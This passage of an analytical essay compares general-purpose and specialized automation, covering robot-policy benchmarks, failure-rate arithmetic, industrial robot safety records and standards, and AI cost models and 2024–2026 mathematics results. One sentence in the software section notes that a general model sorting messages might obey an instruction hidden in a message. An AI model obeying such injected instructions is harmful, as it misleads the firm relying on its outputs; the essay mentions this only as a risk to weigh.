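| π0.5 | 77.7 seconds | 13.8% (12.2–15.7%) | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 seconds | 13.3% (12.0–15.2%) | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 seconds | 10.5% (9.2–13.2%) | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 seconds | 6.4% (5.7–7.5%) | 18.6% |

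The averages count each item the robot permanently lost as taking 240 seconds. Even the best models took about seven times as long as a person steering the same arm, and a person working by hand would presumably be faster than that.

The two leading models had broad training and worked about 30% faster than ACT by this measure. But ACT was the most likely of the four to finish a given item faster than a person, because it was quick when things went well and lost more time when they didn't. So even with the same robot, task and data, whether the broad models beat ACT depends on how speed is measured.

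Small details of the test can matter more than the choice of model. In one case, switching which side the camera and the bin were on changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points. Arkhangelskiy also reviewed 13 well-known robot papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and gave no confidence intervals. With 15 trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so many published rankings of robot policies could be due to chance.

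### Time between failures

A success rate that looks high in a laboratory can be far too low for a factory, because a factory robot repeats its task all day. If each attempt takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p, the average working time between failures is:

t / (1 − p)

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time on a 30-second task fails about once every ten minutes. The last column of the table below assumes that a person takes two minutes to fix each failure and never has to walk between robots or deal with two failures at once.

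| Success rate | Failures in eight hours of work | Average working time between failures | Most robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48 | 10 minutes | 6 |
| 99% | About 10 | 50 minutes | 26 |
| 99.9% | About 1 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 251 |
| 99.99% | About 0.1 | 83 hours | 2,501 |

Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% lets one person look after more than four times as many robots. Failures are a bigger problem on a production line. If ten robots with a 95% success rate work in series without buffers, one of them fails for every minute that the line runs. If each repair takes two minutes, the line stands still two-thirds of the time.

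The calculation applies only to failures that the robot can't fix by trying again, so a policy that recovers well could be useful even with a lower success rate on its first try.

Measured results are still far from the bottom of the table. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 64 of 100 real trials, with a typical success taking 34.9 seconds. If failed attempts take equally long, the robot fails about once every 97 seconds. A modified version succeeded 67 times and took 26.5 seconds. On the same assumption, it would fail 45 times an hour instead of 37 because it makes more attempts, but it would succeed 91 times an hour instead of 66. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each failure is.

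According to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a page for a talk about PhAIL, the robot ran for about four minutes between human assists. If each assist took two minutes, one person could keep three such robots going. With each robot working at a seventh of the speed of a person steering an arm, the three together would move less than half as much as that person could by steering one.

Most experiments are also too small to show whether a policy is reliable enough for a factory. Even if a policy succeeded in all 50 attempts in a test like Toyota's, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 6% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours of testing for one task under one set of conditions. This is practical for a company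 that plans to sell thousands of robots for the same job, but less so for one whose robot will do a hundred different jobs.

### Comparison with programmed machines

The Toyota, Physical Intelligence and PhAIL experiments compare learned policies with one another or with people steering the same robots. None includes a conventionally programmed machine, so they can't show whether a learned policy would be a better purchase.

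Programmed machines work best when parts arrive in the same place every time, and learned policies are most useful where this isn't possible. For example, nobody can write out a fixed series of movements for folding a heap of mixed laundry, so a learned policy that succeeds 80% of the time may have no programmed alternative.

Box assembly would make a good test because packaging companies already use machines that fold cardboard boxes. Amin and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the robot assembled, labelled and stacked a box within ten minutes. A robot could meet that standard while producing six boxes an hour. Such a robot might still suit a firm that needs a few boxes in each of many sizes, but a firm that needs thousands of the same size would clearly be better off buying the folding machine.

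The choice of benchmarks also favours generalists. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that tests of these policies usually measure how well they handle unfamiliar conditions rather than repeatability, speed or safety. It adds that the policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. A factory can make the task much easier for a learned policy by bolting down the camera and putting the parts in a fixture, but it then has much less reason to use one.

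## Autonomy and safety: how narrow machines are kept in bounds

Nobody approves each movement of a robot arm, though someone may have to pick up a part it drops. Most machines in factories and warehouses work this way, so their record shows what happens when firms let machines act without approval for each movement.

### Approval before the work starts

A machinist at a hand-operated lathe decided on each cut while making it. When transfer machines, numerical control and robots took over that work, firms did not hire people to approve each cut in advance. The usual definition of an industrial robot includes acting on its own. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, quote the International Federation of Robotics as calling these robots "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, and multipurpose machines".

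People still control robots step by step during setup. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes two modes in its technical manual. In manual mode, a trained worker may stand within reach of the arm and teach it a job with a portable control. The worker has to hold a switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if the switch moves out of it. The robot may not move faster than 250 millimetres a second. In automatic mode, a conventional robot runs its program at working speed and everyone stays out of its reach.

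In one exception, a worker steers the robot during normal production. For example, the robot takes the weight of a heavy box while the worker guides the box onto a truck, and the robot moves only while the worker presses a control. This suits jobs where a person has to be present anyway. Elsewhere, firms use step-by-step control to prepare the work and then switch it off. The equipment for it normally comes with the robot, so some of these firms would presumably have kept it on if it were worthwhile in ordinary production.

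### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a robot takes three seconds to place a part, and a person takes another three seconds to check and approve each placement. Let h be the person's share of the original cycle, which here is one half. By Amdahl's law, if the robot becomes k times as fast, output rises by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

| Robot's speed | Time per part | Parts per hour | Person's share of the cycle |
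|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 seconds | 600 | 50% |
| 2 times as fast | 4.5 seconds | 800 | 67% |
| 10 times as fast | 3.3 seconds | 1,091 | 91% |
| Infinitely fast | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 100% |

With the approval step in place, even an infinitely fast robot would only double the output. Dropping that step would double the original robot's output too, and would let a robot ten times as fast place 12,000 parts an hour.

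The person could instead check the next placement while the robot carries out the current one. That would immediately raise output to 1,200 parts an hour, but making the robot faster would not raise it further. Adding reviewers would, but each additional 1,200 parts an hour would require paying another reviewer.

Approving a whole program saves nearly all the time that approving each movement would take. Suppose engineers spend 40 hours testing a program, and the robot then repeats its ten-second cycle 500,000 times. The testing takes less than 3% of the total time. If a person spent ten seconds approving each cycle, the approvals would take almost 1,400 hours.

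One approval can cover half a million cycles only because the cycles are alike. According to OSHA, a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, although a complex program may include movements so rare that they surprise workers.

As with Branwen's trading algorithm, this is a reason to stop approving each action, but not to make the machine more general. If anything, people can more easily stop approving a narrow machine's actions, because engineers can test it much more thoroughly in advance than a machine that starts an unfamiliar job every hour.

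In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen uses chess players and airline pilots as examples of human error, and he doubts that pilots who supervise autopilots make flying safer overall. People also make mistakes when they program robots. OSHA describes workers who tell a robot to move left and see it move right, for instance because it hangs from the ceiling. It also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened during programming, testing and repair rather than normal operation. But people are also closest to the robot at those times, so the studies don't show that human control caused the accidents.

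### Fences, interlocks and stops

The main international rules for robot safety are in ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the whole installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the fence. Since 7 September 2026, EU authorities have presumed that a manufacturer who follows the standard meets the machinery-safety requirements it covers. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, explains this presumption in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

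A typical robot cell protects people in several ways:

- A fence keeps them out of the arm's reach.
- An interlock, which is a switch on the gate, stops the robot when someone opens it. A light curtain or a pressure-sensitive mat can do the same at an opening in the fence.
- Limits in the control system restrict how fast and how far the arm can move.
- Before repairs, workers disconnect the power and lock the switch, so that nobody can turn the robot back on while they are inside.

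The 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also lists how dependable each should be. A protective stop, such as the one a gate switch triggers, has a default rating of "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. An emergency stop has a lower default rating, which is reasonable for a backup that helps only if somebody notices the danger and presses a button in time.

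These protections don't depend on how well the robot does its job. A learned policy that failed every ten minutes in a fenced cell would spoil a lot of parts, but the gate switch would still stop the arm when someone opened the gate.

OSHA's manual also calls for a separate risk assessment for each installation, even when two robots are identical, because they may handle different parts, or one may stand beside a walkway and the other beside a wall, where it could trap someone. A team that includes workers lists the tasks, the hazards of each task and the measures that reduce those hazards. Engineers then test whether the measures work. Later, they can check whether anyone has changed the safety settings by comparing a checksum, a short code calculated from those settings, with the original checksum.

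### Deaths and injuries

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched descriptions of fatal accidents in a national census and found 41 that involved robots, or fewer than two a year. By comparison, all work injuries in the country killed more than 5,000 people in 2019. The annual number of robot-related deaths stayed roughly level while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot probably fell.

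Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths, and 24 happened during maintenance. Where the description gave details, the worker was usually freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one accident that OSHA describes, a contractor cleaned part of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the contractor.

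Maintenance accounted for 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. This may mean that fences became better at protecting everyone else. But the accident descriptions also became longer, so some of the early ones may not have mentioned maintenance.

Safety equipment can create a hazard. The US public health agency CDC (1985) reported that a robot crushed a worker against a fixed pole inside the robot's working area. Neither the operator nor the other workers seem to have recognized that the pole was dangerous. OSHA describes a similar accident in which the pole had been installed for safety.

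Injuries are much more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 robot-related claims, of which 85% involved no more than a week off work. Claims fell by 51% over the period, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. However, workplace injuries of all kinds also became less common in the United States during those years.

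About three-quarters of the Ohio claims involved what the researchers classed as collaboration between a worker and a robot. This doesn't show that collaborative robots are especially dangerous, because the researchers had only one to three sentences about each injury and didn't know how many hours people had spent working with each kind of robot. At least 19% of the claims involved a robot with its power off, and a fifth involved overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, so an interlock would have prevented few of these injuries.

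Accident counts also leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. Gihleb and colleagues estimated the net effect from about 446,000 yearly injury records for American workplaces from 2005 to 2011. They didn't know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each area's exposure from its industries. Areas with growing injury problems might also buy more robots, which would distort a simple comparison. To avoid this, they used only the robot growth predicted from each area's 1970 mix of industries and from robot use in the same industries in Europe.

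An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16%. In manufacturing, the reduction was 28%. The actual increase in robots over the period was about a quarter as large, which implies a reduction of about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers. Areas that later gained more robots were not already getting safer between 1996 and 2001, which strengthens the case that robots caused the reduction. But the robots had no clear effect on injuries serious enough to keep people off work.

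A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Sites with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive-motion problems, George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports. Workers at those sites found the job less exhausting but more repetitive, and some had to pick two to three times as many items.

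The two studies' results probably differ because the robots did different work. Factory robots took over heavy lifting and welding, while Amazon's took over the walking and left people to repeat the remaining movements faster. If every worker's pick rate had doubled or tripled, non-severe injuries per item would have fallen by roughly 10 to 40%, even though each worker's risk rose.

Simpler comparisons of Amazon's sites conflict. Engadget reports that the news organization Reveal found a 50% higher rate of serious injuries at robotic warehouses from 2016 to 2019, while Amazon says its robotic sites had lower injury rates than its other sites in 2022. The robotic sites may differ from the others in more than their use of robots, and the sources may define serious injuries differently. Even when every robot stays on its closed floor, raising the targets of the people who work at the edge can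 lead to injuries.

### Robots outside the fence

Fences take up space and prevent people and robots from working on the same part. In a collaborative application, engineers replace some or all of the fence with other protection. They can use sensors to slow or stop the robot as someone approaches, or limit its speed and force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. A moving arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so slowing it from 1 metre per second to 0.25 metres per second leaves it with one-sixteenth of the energy.

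This safety lowers output. OSHA notes that robots with limited force usually work much more slowly and carry much lighter loads than they could. Under Whitney's price-time rule, a slower robot has to be cheaper, though the owner also saves the cost of a fence. Some installations combine the two methods and run the robot fast when nobody is near.

ISO 10218 now limits the pressure and force of contact. It distinguishes a brief push from trapping a hand against a table, because a trapped person can't move away. It also sets easier control requirements for a class of very weak robots. But even a slow, weak arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife, and ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the ISO working group avoids the word "cobot" because the application is collaborative, not the robot.

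Mobile robots can endanger people who never went near a robot cell. They accounted for 7 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study and 6% of the Ohio claims, but these shares partly reflect how few mobile robots there were. One Ohio worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot itself excludes driving hazards when an arm is mounted on a driverless truck. A separate American standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots. A wheeled vehicle on level ground can at least brake and stay where it is.

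The usual way to make a robot arm safe is to cut its power, but this can create a new danger with a legged humanoid, which may fall over. Brooks argues that today's full-size walking robots aren't safe to stand near. They balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into their legs, and if they fall, the legs can swing freely and hit someone hard. When a reader asked why the robot couldn't cut power to its motors as soon as it detected a fall, Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast and the heavy machine would still land on anyone beneath it.

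Small humanoids can give a misleading impression of how safe larger ones are. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as large in every direction has eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy. If it topples over, it releases sixteen times the energy, because its weight also falls twice as far. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor releases up to about 530 joules when it falls, while a half-size version releases about 33. Brooks has a commercial interest here too, but anyone can check this part of his argument.

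He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This creates a keep-out circle of about 28 square metres that moves with the robot. He doesn't expect regulators to let such robots share a space with people until someone designs a much safer way for them to walk.

A commenter who appeared to work for Digit's maker, Agility, replied that industrial safety standards need to expand to include humanoids and that this work was under way. By 2025, ISO had started on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The commenter thought Digit could be ready to leave its enclosure within 24 months, which Brooks doubted. Until then, the commenter said, a factory can separate a humanoid from people as it would any other robot. But a humanoid that needs an enclosure loses much of its advantage over a robot arm, because the customer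 still has to change the site.

### Narrow tasks and bounded workplaces

Narrowness did little by itself to protect people within a robot's reach. A robot that can do only one job can still crush someone while doing it, and Layne thinks most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. Most of the deaths happened during maintenance, when people go near the machine to do things like clear a jam. This suggests that keeping people and robots apart protected people more than the robots' limited abilities did.

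Narrowness made that separation easier. Engineers can put a fence around a machine that does one job in one place, and they can test nearly everything it will do. The fence also depends on the machine's limited abilities, since a robot arm can't unbolt itself from the floor or open the gate.

Testing also takes less time for a machine that rarely changes jobs. Suppose it takes 40 hours to assess and test the safety of each new job. A dedicated machine would need this once, but a general-purpose robot that starts a new job every week would need about 2,000 hours a year, or one engineer working full time. A strong fence around everything a robot arm can reach would reduce the work, because it would protect people whichever program the robot ran. Engineers would still have to check whether a new gripper could throw a part over the fence. A robot that walks from job to job would need either a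 much larger enclosure or a way to operate safely around people.

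## Does the pattern carry over from machines to software?

A robot that moves to a new job usually needs another gripper and another safety assessment. A language model, a foundation model trained mainly on text, can translate a contract for one customer and write a database query for the next with only a change to the prompt, the written request. Several of the variables that decided the industrial cases reflect the cost of physical equipment, so each needs checking before anyone applies the evidence from factories to AI.

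### Copies, idle time and changeovers

A car maker has to buy each welding robot it wants, whereas an AI developer that has trained one model can start another copy on any suitable processor and pay only for the computing power. Figure argued for a single humanoid design on the grounds that many customers would share its development cost. That argument is stronger for software because each extra copy is nearly free.

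Idle time also matters less for software. A harvester may stand idle for 46 weeks a year, but an AI provider can use the same processors for translation in the morning and coding in the afternoon. This works whether one general model does both jobs or the provider loads a different specialized model for each. Idle time is mainly a problem for a firm that reserves a processor for its own small model. If the processor costs $2 an hour and can handle 3,600 requests an hour, each request costs less than 0.06 cents at full load, but almost 6 cents if only 36 arrive each hour.

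For a general model, the closest equivalent to a machine's changeover is reading the instructions for a task. Suppose a firm's rules for handling insurance claims take up 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and each claim takes up 500. The rules then make up about 91% of what a general model reads, while a model fine-tuned for claims might not need them at all. But providers can store the rules in processed form and reuse them. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of theorem-proving AI, puts the price of rereading stored text at about a tenth of the normal price. At that rate, the general model's reading cost falls by about 82%, and most of the fine-tuned model's saving disappears.

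Testing is the part of a changeover that still takes a long time with software. Someone can write a new prompt in minutes, but a firm that cares about errors may need days to test how well the model does the new job.

### Running cost, speed and predictability

A specialized model can still be cheaper to run if it is smaller. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 5 billion active parameters needs about a hundredth as much computing per token as one with 500 billion.

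The break-even formula applies here, with the general model as the flexible machine. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 (an invented figure) on data, training and tests to prepare a small specialized model. The general model already exists, so the firm pays only for each request.

| Prices | General model, per request | Specialized model, per request | Requests needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
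| Starting point | 2 cents | 0.1 cents | 2.6 million |
| Both ten times cheaper | 0.2 cents | 0.01 cents | 26 million |
| Only the general model ten times cheaper | 0.2 cents | 0.1 cents | 50 million |

At the starting prices, a bank that sorts 10 million messages a month would recover the $50,000 preparation cost in about eight days, while a law firm with 20,000 documents a year would need more than a century. Cheaper computing makes a specialized model slower to recover that cost, even if both models' running costs fall by the same percentage, because the saving on each request shrinks while the preparation cost stays the same. AI could also reduce the preparation cost, for example by writing training examples, so the break-even point might not keep rising.

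Specialized models may also have short lives. If a better general model makes one obsolete after a year, the firm must recover $62,500 in that year, by Whitney's formula with a 25% return. But the firm can usually keep its data and tests and use them to adapt the newer model. Ford's building-block transfer machines offered a similar saving.

Speed can matter more than price. A bank has a fraction of a second to accept or refuse a card payment, which rules out a model that reasons for a minute. Predictability can matter too, though it is harder to measure. A small model that sorts messages into ten categories can only choose a category, so its owner can test it thoroughly. A general model doing the same job might follow an instruction hidden in a message. Restricting its answers to the same ten categories prevents most of the possible harm, but a hidden instruction could still make it choose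 the wrong one.

### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

In a 2023 critique of comprehensive AI services, Matthew Barnett argued for sharing training costs across tasks. Drexler's report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest tasks, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Barnett thought this approach made sense when training runs were small but became extremely wasteful once good performance required enormous ones.

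He supposed that automating each task separately would cost $1 trillion, while a general model would cost $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task would cost $1 trillion either way. Ten tasks would cost $10 trillion with separate models but only $1.009 trillion with the general one.

More generally, let G be the cost of the general model, A the cost of adapting it to a task, and S the cost of building a specialist from scratch. The general model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds:

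G / (S − A)

With Barnett's figures, the break-even point is one task. If a specialist cost $2 billion instead of $1 trillion, it would be 999 tasks. His example therefore depends on a narrow system costing about as much as a general one. That is a reasonable estimate for translation, which can require knowledge of almost anything people write about, but far too high for chess. In Toyota's robot experiments, the generalist would have saved as many demonstrations as its training data contained after a couple of hundred tasks.

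Barnett concluded that automation could arrive suddenly after a long period in which little seemed to happen, contrary to what Hanson expected. He also concluded that a few firms would supply the general models, because few could afford to train them. Most AI services would be modified versions of those models, so they could inherit the same faults.

He still expected specialization to survive because general models cost more to run. After fine-tuning a general model, a developer would want to compress it as far as the task allowed. An AI chief executive might need very broad abilities, but an AI translator could get by with much less computing. Developers would still need a general model to make these specialists, though their customers may never use one directly.

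Drexler revisited his report in the same year and accepted part of this. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single general technology turned out to be able to translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He thought this fitted his broader model, since developers use prompts and fine-tuning to adapt general models to focused roles. He also conceded that language models significantly weaken, but don't defeat, his argument that a single general agent would be too complex, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable than a group of task-focused agents.

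This update changes what a service is. If a prompt is enough to create one, a service can be a general model in a temporary role. We therefore can't infer from the number of services on sale that the models behind them are narrow.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics is a good test because specialized and general systems have tried the same problems, and a computer can check many of the answers. Much of the work uses Lean, a programming language for proofs. An AI system or a person writes out each step, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows.

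Specialized systems led at first. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs by trial and error, performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad for high-school students. In July 2025, a model that OpenAI described as a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal result. But Aristotle, a system with components specially trained for Lean, also reached gold-medal level in 2025, so the two approaches were roughly even that year.

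*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a model works on a problem can matter more than whether the model is specialized. The paper tested a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a model specialized for the proof checker Lean on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Each had 128 chances to write a complete proof in one go, and neither solved any of the problems. When the general model was then allowed to split problems into smaller ones, read Lean's error messages and revise its work, it solved all twelve.

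Kung and colleagues also wrote Lean versions of 60 Olympiad-style problems. The general model solved under 10% of them in one go and 70% with LEAP, compared with 48% for Aristotle and 5% for specialized models working alone. Some of LEAP's lead over Aristotle may reflect a newer underlying model. Kung and colleagues also acknowledge that specialized provers often beat general models without such a method on some benchmarks.

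Moalla and colleagues went further and removed most of the method. Their program, h1, keeps a model working on a proof in a simple loop:

- The model edits a Lean file and sees any errors after each edit.
- It submits the file when it thinks the proof is complete, or when it runs out of turns.
- If the checker rejects the proof, the model summarizes what it has established and learned, then starts another round.

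Nothing in the loop tells the model how to divide up the problem. General models in this loop did better than the published scores of specialized provers:

| System | Kind of model | Advanced algebra problems solved, out of 100 | Research conjectures with known solutions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Specialized | – | 50 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Specialized | 34 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | General, inexpensive | 43 | 64 |
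| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | General, advanced | 90 | 78 |

The inexpensive general model matched AlphaProof's 50 with an estimated spending limit of under $0.30 per problem. But the specialized systems had different amounts of computing power and may have been older, so the table doesn't compare the two approaches on equal terms.

A better-controlled comparison is between h1 and specialized workflows, in which engineers decide in advance how a general model should plan and divide its work. Moalla and colleagues often ran h1 on the same model as the workflow it was compared with. Across 707 problems, they found only two that a specialized workflow solved and h1 did not, and h1 solved one of those with a newer model. A Google DeepMind system that includes AlphaProof solved the other, an open problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. All sixteen of h1's attempts at that problem ended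 when Lean ran out of time.

The prices show how quickly a specialized workflow can lose its value. The developers of Numina, another proving system, built a special procedure with a $1,000 budget for the hardest 2025 Putnam problem. A general model in h1 solved it for $81.52. That model needed $565 for all twelve problems, while a later model solved a different Lean version of the same twelve for about $82.

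In factories, orderly surroundings favoured dedicated machines, and Lean makes mathematics about as orderly as intellectual work can be. General models still did well in Lean, probably because their many other uses helped pay for their training. General models can also be trained in mathematics, but their developers don't fully disclose the training data, and Moalla and colleagues couldn't measure how much earlier exposure to the problems had helped.

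### How general were the models that did research?

The research results of 2026 came from models that varied in how general they were, and their generality is only partly known. In May, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about points at equal distances (Shein, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*).

In August, Anthropic described work by an unreleased version of its Claude model on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a function connected with prime numbers equals zero. The model proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the predicted line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. It worked in Claude Code, a general coding agent. The employee who prompted it wasn't a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. This is good evidence that the system didn't need an expert to lead it or a workflow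 designed for number theory.

OpenAI's next result is harder to classify. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that about 10,000 agents, all powered by an internal model, had settled a 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion by proving that a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI reported record scores on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", but did not say how much of the model's training was mathematical.

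By 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 open problems across most areas of mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers did not have to build a separate system for each branch. In October the company released 722 of the model's papers, covering 372 groups of results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

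Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November, working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. It shows what an expert and an AI model can do together, so it is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that these models' intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. If so, they could be more general than AlphaProof but still much narrower than a person.

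### Chess, proteins and small models

Specialized programs have lasted longer where the task never changes. A chess engine such as Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. A general model that reasoned about each position in words would be far slower, and it could run the engine to find a strong move. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and its public database holds more than 200 million predictions.

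The rules of chess and the way proteins fold don't change, so programs for these tasks have long product lives, in the terms of the cost models. They also have enormous volumes. Their continued use suggests that buyers have little reason to replace a narrow program that is already fast, cheap and accurate. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because nobody has spent the same amount on a general model for the same jobs.

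They also came from fairly general methods. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, used the same learning procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game had its own separately trained network. This is close to Drexler's original arrangement, in which a general development process produces narrow products.

Specialized models can also compete in routine language work. A developer can have a large model answer many examples of one task, then train a small model to give similar answers. Drexler's 2023 update cited research in which much smaller models, trained this way for particular tasks, outperformed large language models.

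But small models don't have to be specialized. On 672 Putnam problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89% at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Solving all of them with the more advanced GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $17.86 per problem. A firm could reasonably try the cheaper model first and send only the failures to the expensive one. Both models are general, so the saving comes from using less computing on easy problems rather than from specialization. Barnett's argument about running costs is therefore a stronger case for small models than for specialized ones.

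A low price per step can also mislead buyers. When Moalla and colleagues set Gemini 3.1 Pro to reason only briefly, it solved 89 of 100 problems at $20.63 each. With more reasoning, it solved 99 at $5.34 each because it needed far fewer attempts. Buyers therefore have to compare the cost of finished work, as they would with a cheap robot that drops parts.

### General agents with narrow tools

The general models in these experiments relied heavily on specialized programs. In h1, the model can search Lean's library of known results, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof. When Moalla and colleagues removed these tools, leaving only the checker's response to each edit, the number of Putnam problems solved fell from 69 to 49 out of 100. Adding back almost any single search tool recovered most of the loss.

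How the model uses the tools also matters. With the same general model and a $20 limit per problem, an older program called AxProverBase solved only 18 of the 100 problems. It made the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 allowed small corrections.

The division of work between general models and specialists has already shifted. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument in ordinary mathematical language, which Aristotle, a specialized system, turned into a Lean proof. It was the first Erdős problem recognized as solved by AI on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle later failed on two research papers after tens of hours, while a rival system translated all seven of their target theorems into Lean. By September, OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra, a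 general model, for the same kind of translation, and it finished the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

General models thus took over a job that requires judgment, but not the checker's job. The checker applies fixed rules and takes little compute, and persuasive wording can't make it accept a bad proof. A general model would be a poor replacement, because someone would then have to check the model.

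The checker is too narrow to detect whether a formal statement means what people intended. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements that their source listed as open problems. It settled eight, but it also exposed several that someone had written down wrongly. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes. Its Lean statement lacked a necessary condition, so h1 could prove it false in a few lines. A person had to recognize that the fault was in the Lean statement, not the theorem.

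The coordinator in this arrangement is a general agent that can make its own specialists, whereas the software that coordinates the narrow robots in Amazon's warehouses has no general understanding of their work. During its work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude ran about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of short Python programs and tested ideas against known zeros. Each program was extremely narrow and took almost no effort to write. Bostrom's objection that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task looks much weaker when an agent can write it as needed. But the subagents that divided the labour were all copies of the same general model.

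Using narrow tools does not turn an agent into tool AI. Claude chose which programs to write and ran them itself, without a person approving each one.

### General AI in the design office

If a general model can write a narrow program in minutes, it may also be able to design a narrow machine much faster than people can. In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler expects AI to design machines together with the products they make and their surroundings. Computer-controlled cutting tools and 3D printers would then make the parts with little labour, as long as the designs suited those tools. He thinks the important advance is AI's ability to design, not its ability to control robots. Humanoid robots would remain useful for improvised work in places built for people.

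We can test this on the earlier comparison between robots and a chain of 1,000 single-motion devices, each costing $1,000 to build and $5,000 to design, fit and debug.

| What AI makes cheaper | Annual volume at which the devices become cheaper |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 432,000 |
| Design, fitting and debugging, by 90% | 108,000 |
| Design only, by 90%, if it is half of that $5,000 | 270,000 |
| Design, fitting and debugging by 90%, and robots by half | 216,000 |

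The first reduction would make dedicated machines worthwhile for many more products, as Drexler expects. The saving is much smaller if AI can design a machine but people still have to get it working on the factory floor. In the last row, cheaper robots cancel much of the devices' gain. AI could also reduce the work of programming a robot arm and planning its movements, which would make the arm more useful for short jobs. The recent experiment in which a general AI model commanded robots without training on the tasks is some evidence for this.

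Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how AI might speed up physical production, gives general-purpose robots a larger role, at least at first. It predicts that many of the first machines to replace manual workers may be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits a human body. Later designs would not have to be humanoid and would be more efficient. Forethought and Drexler therefore expect a similar outcome, and disagree mainly about how much work general-purpose robots will do before then.

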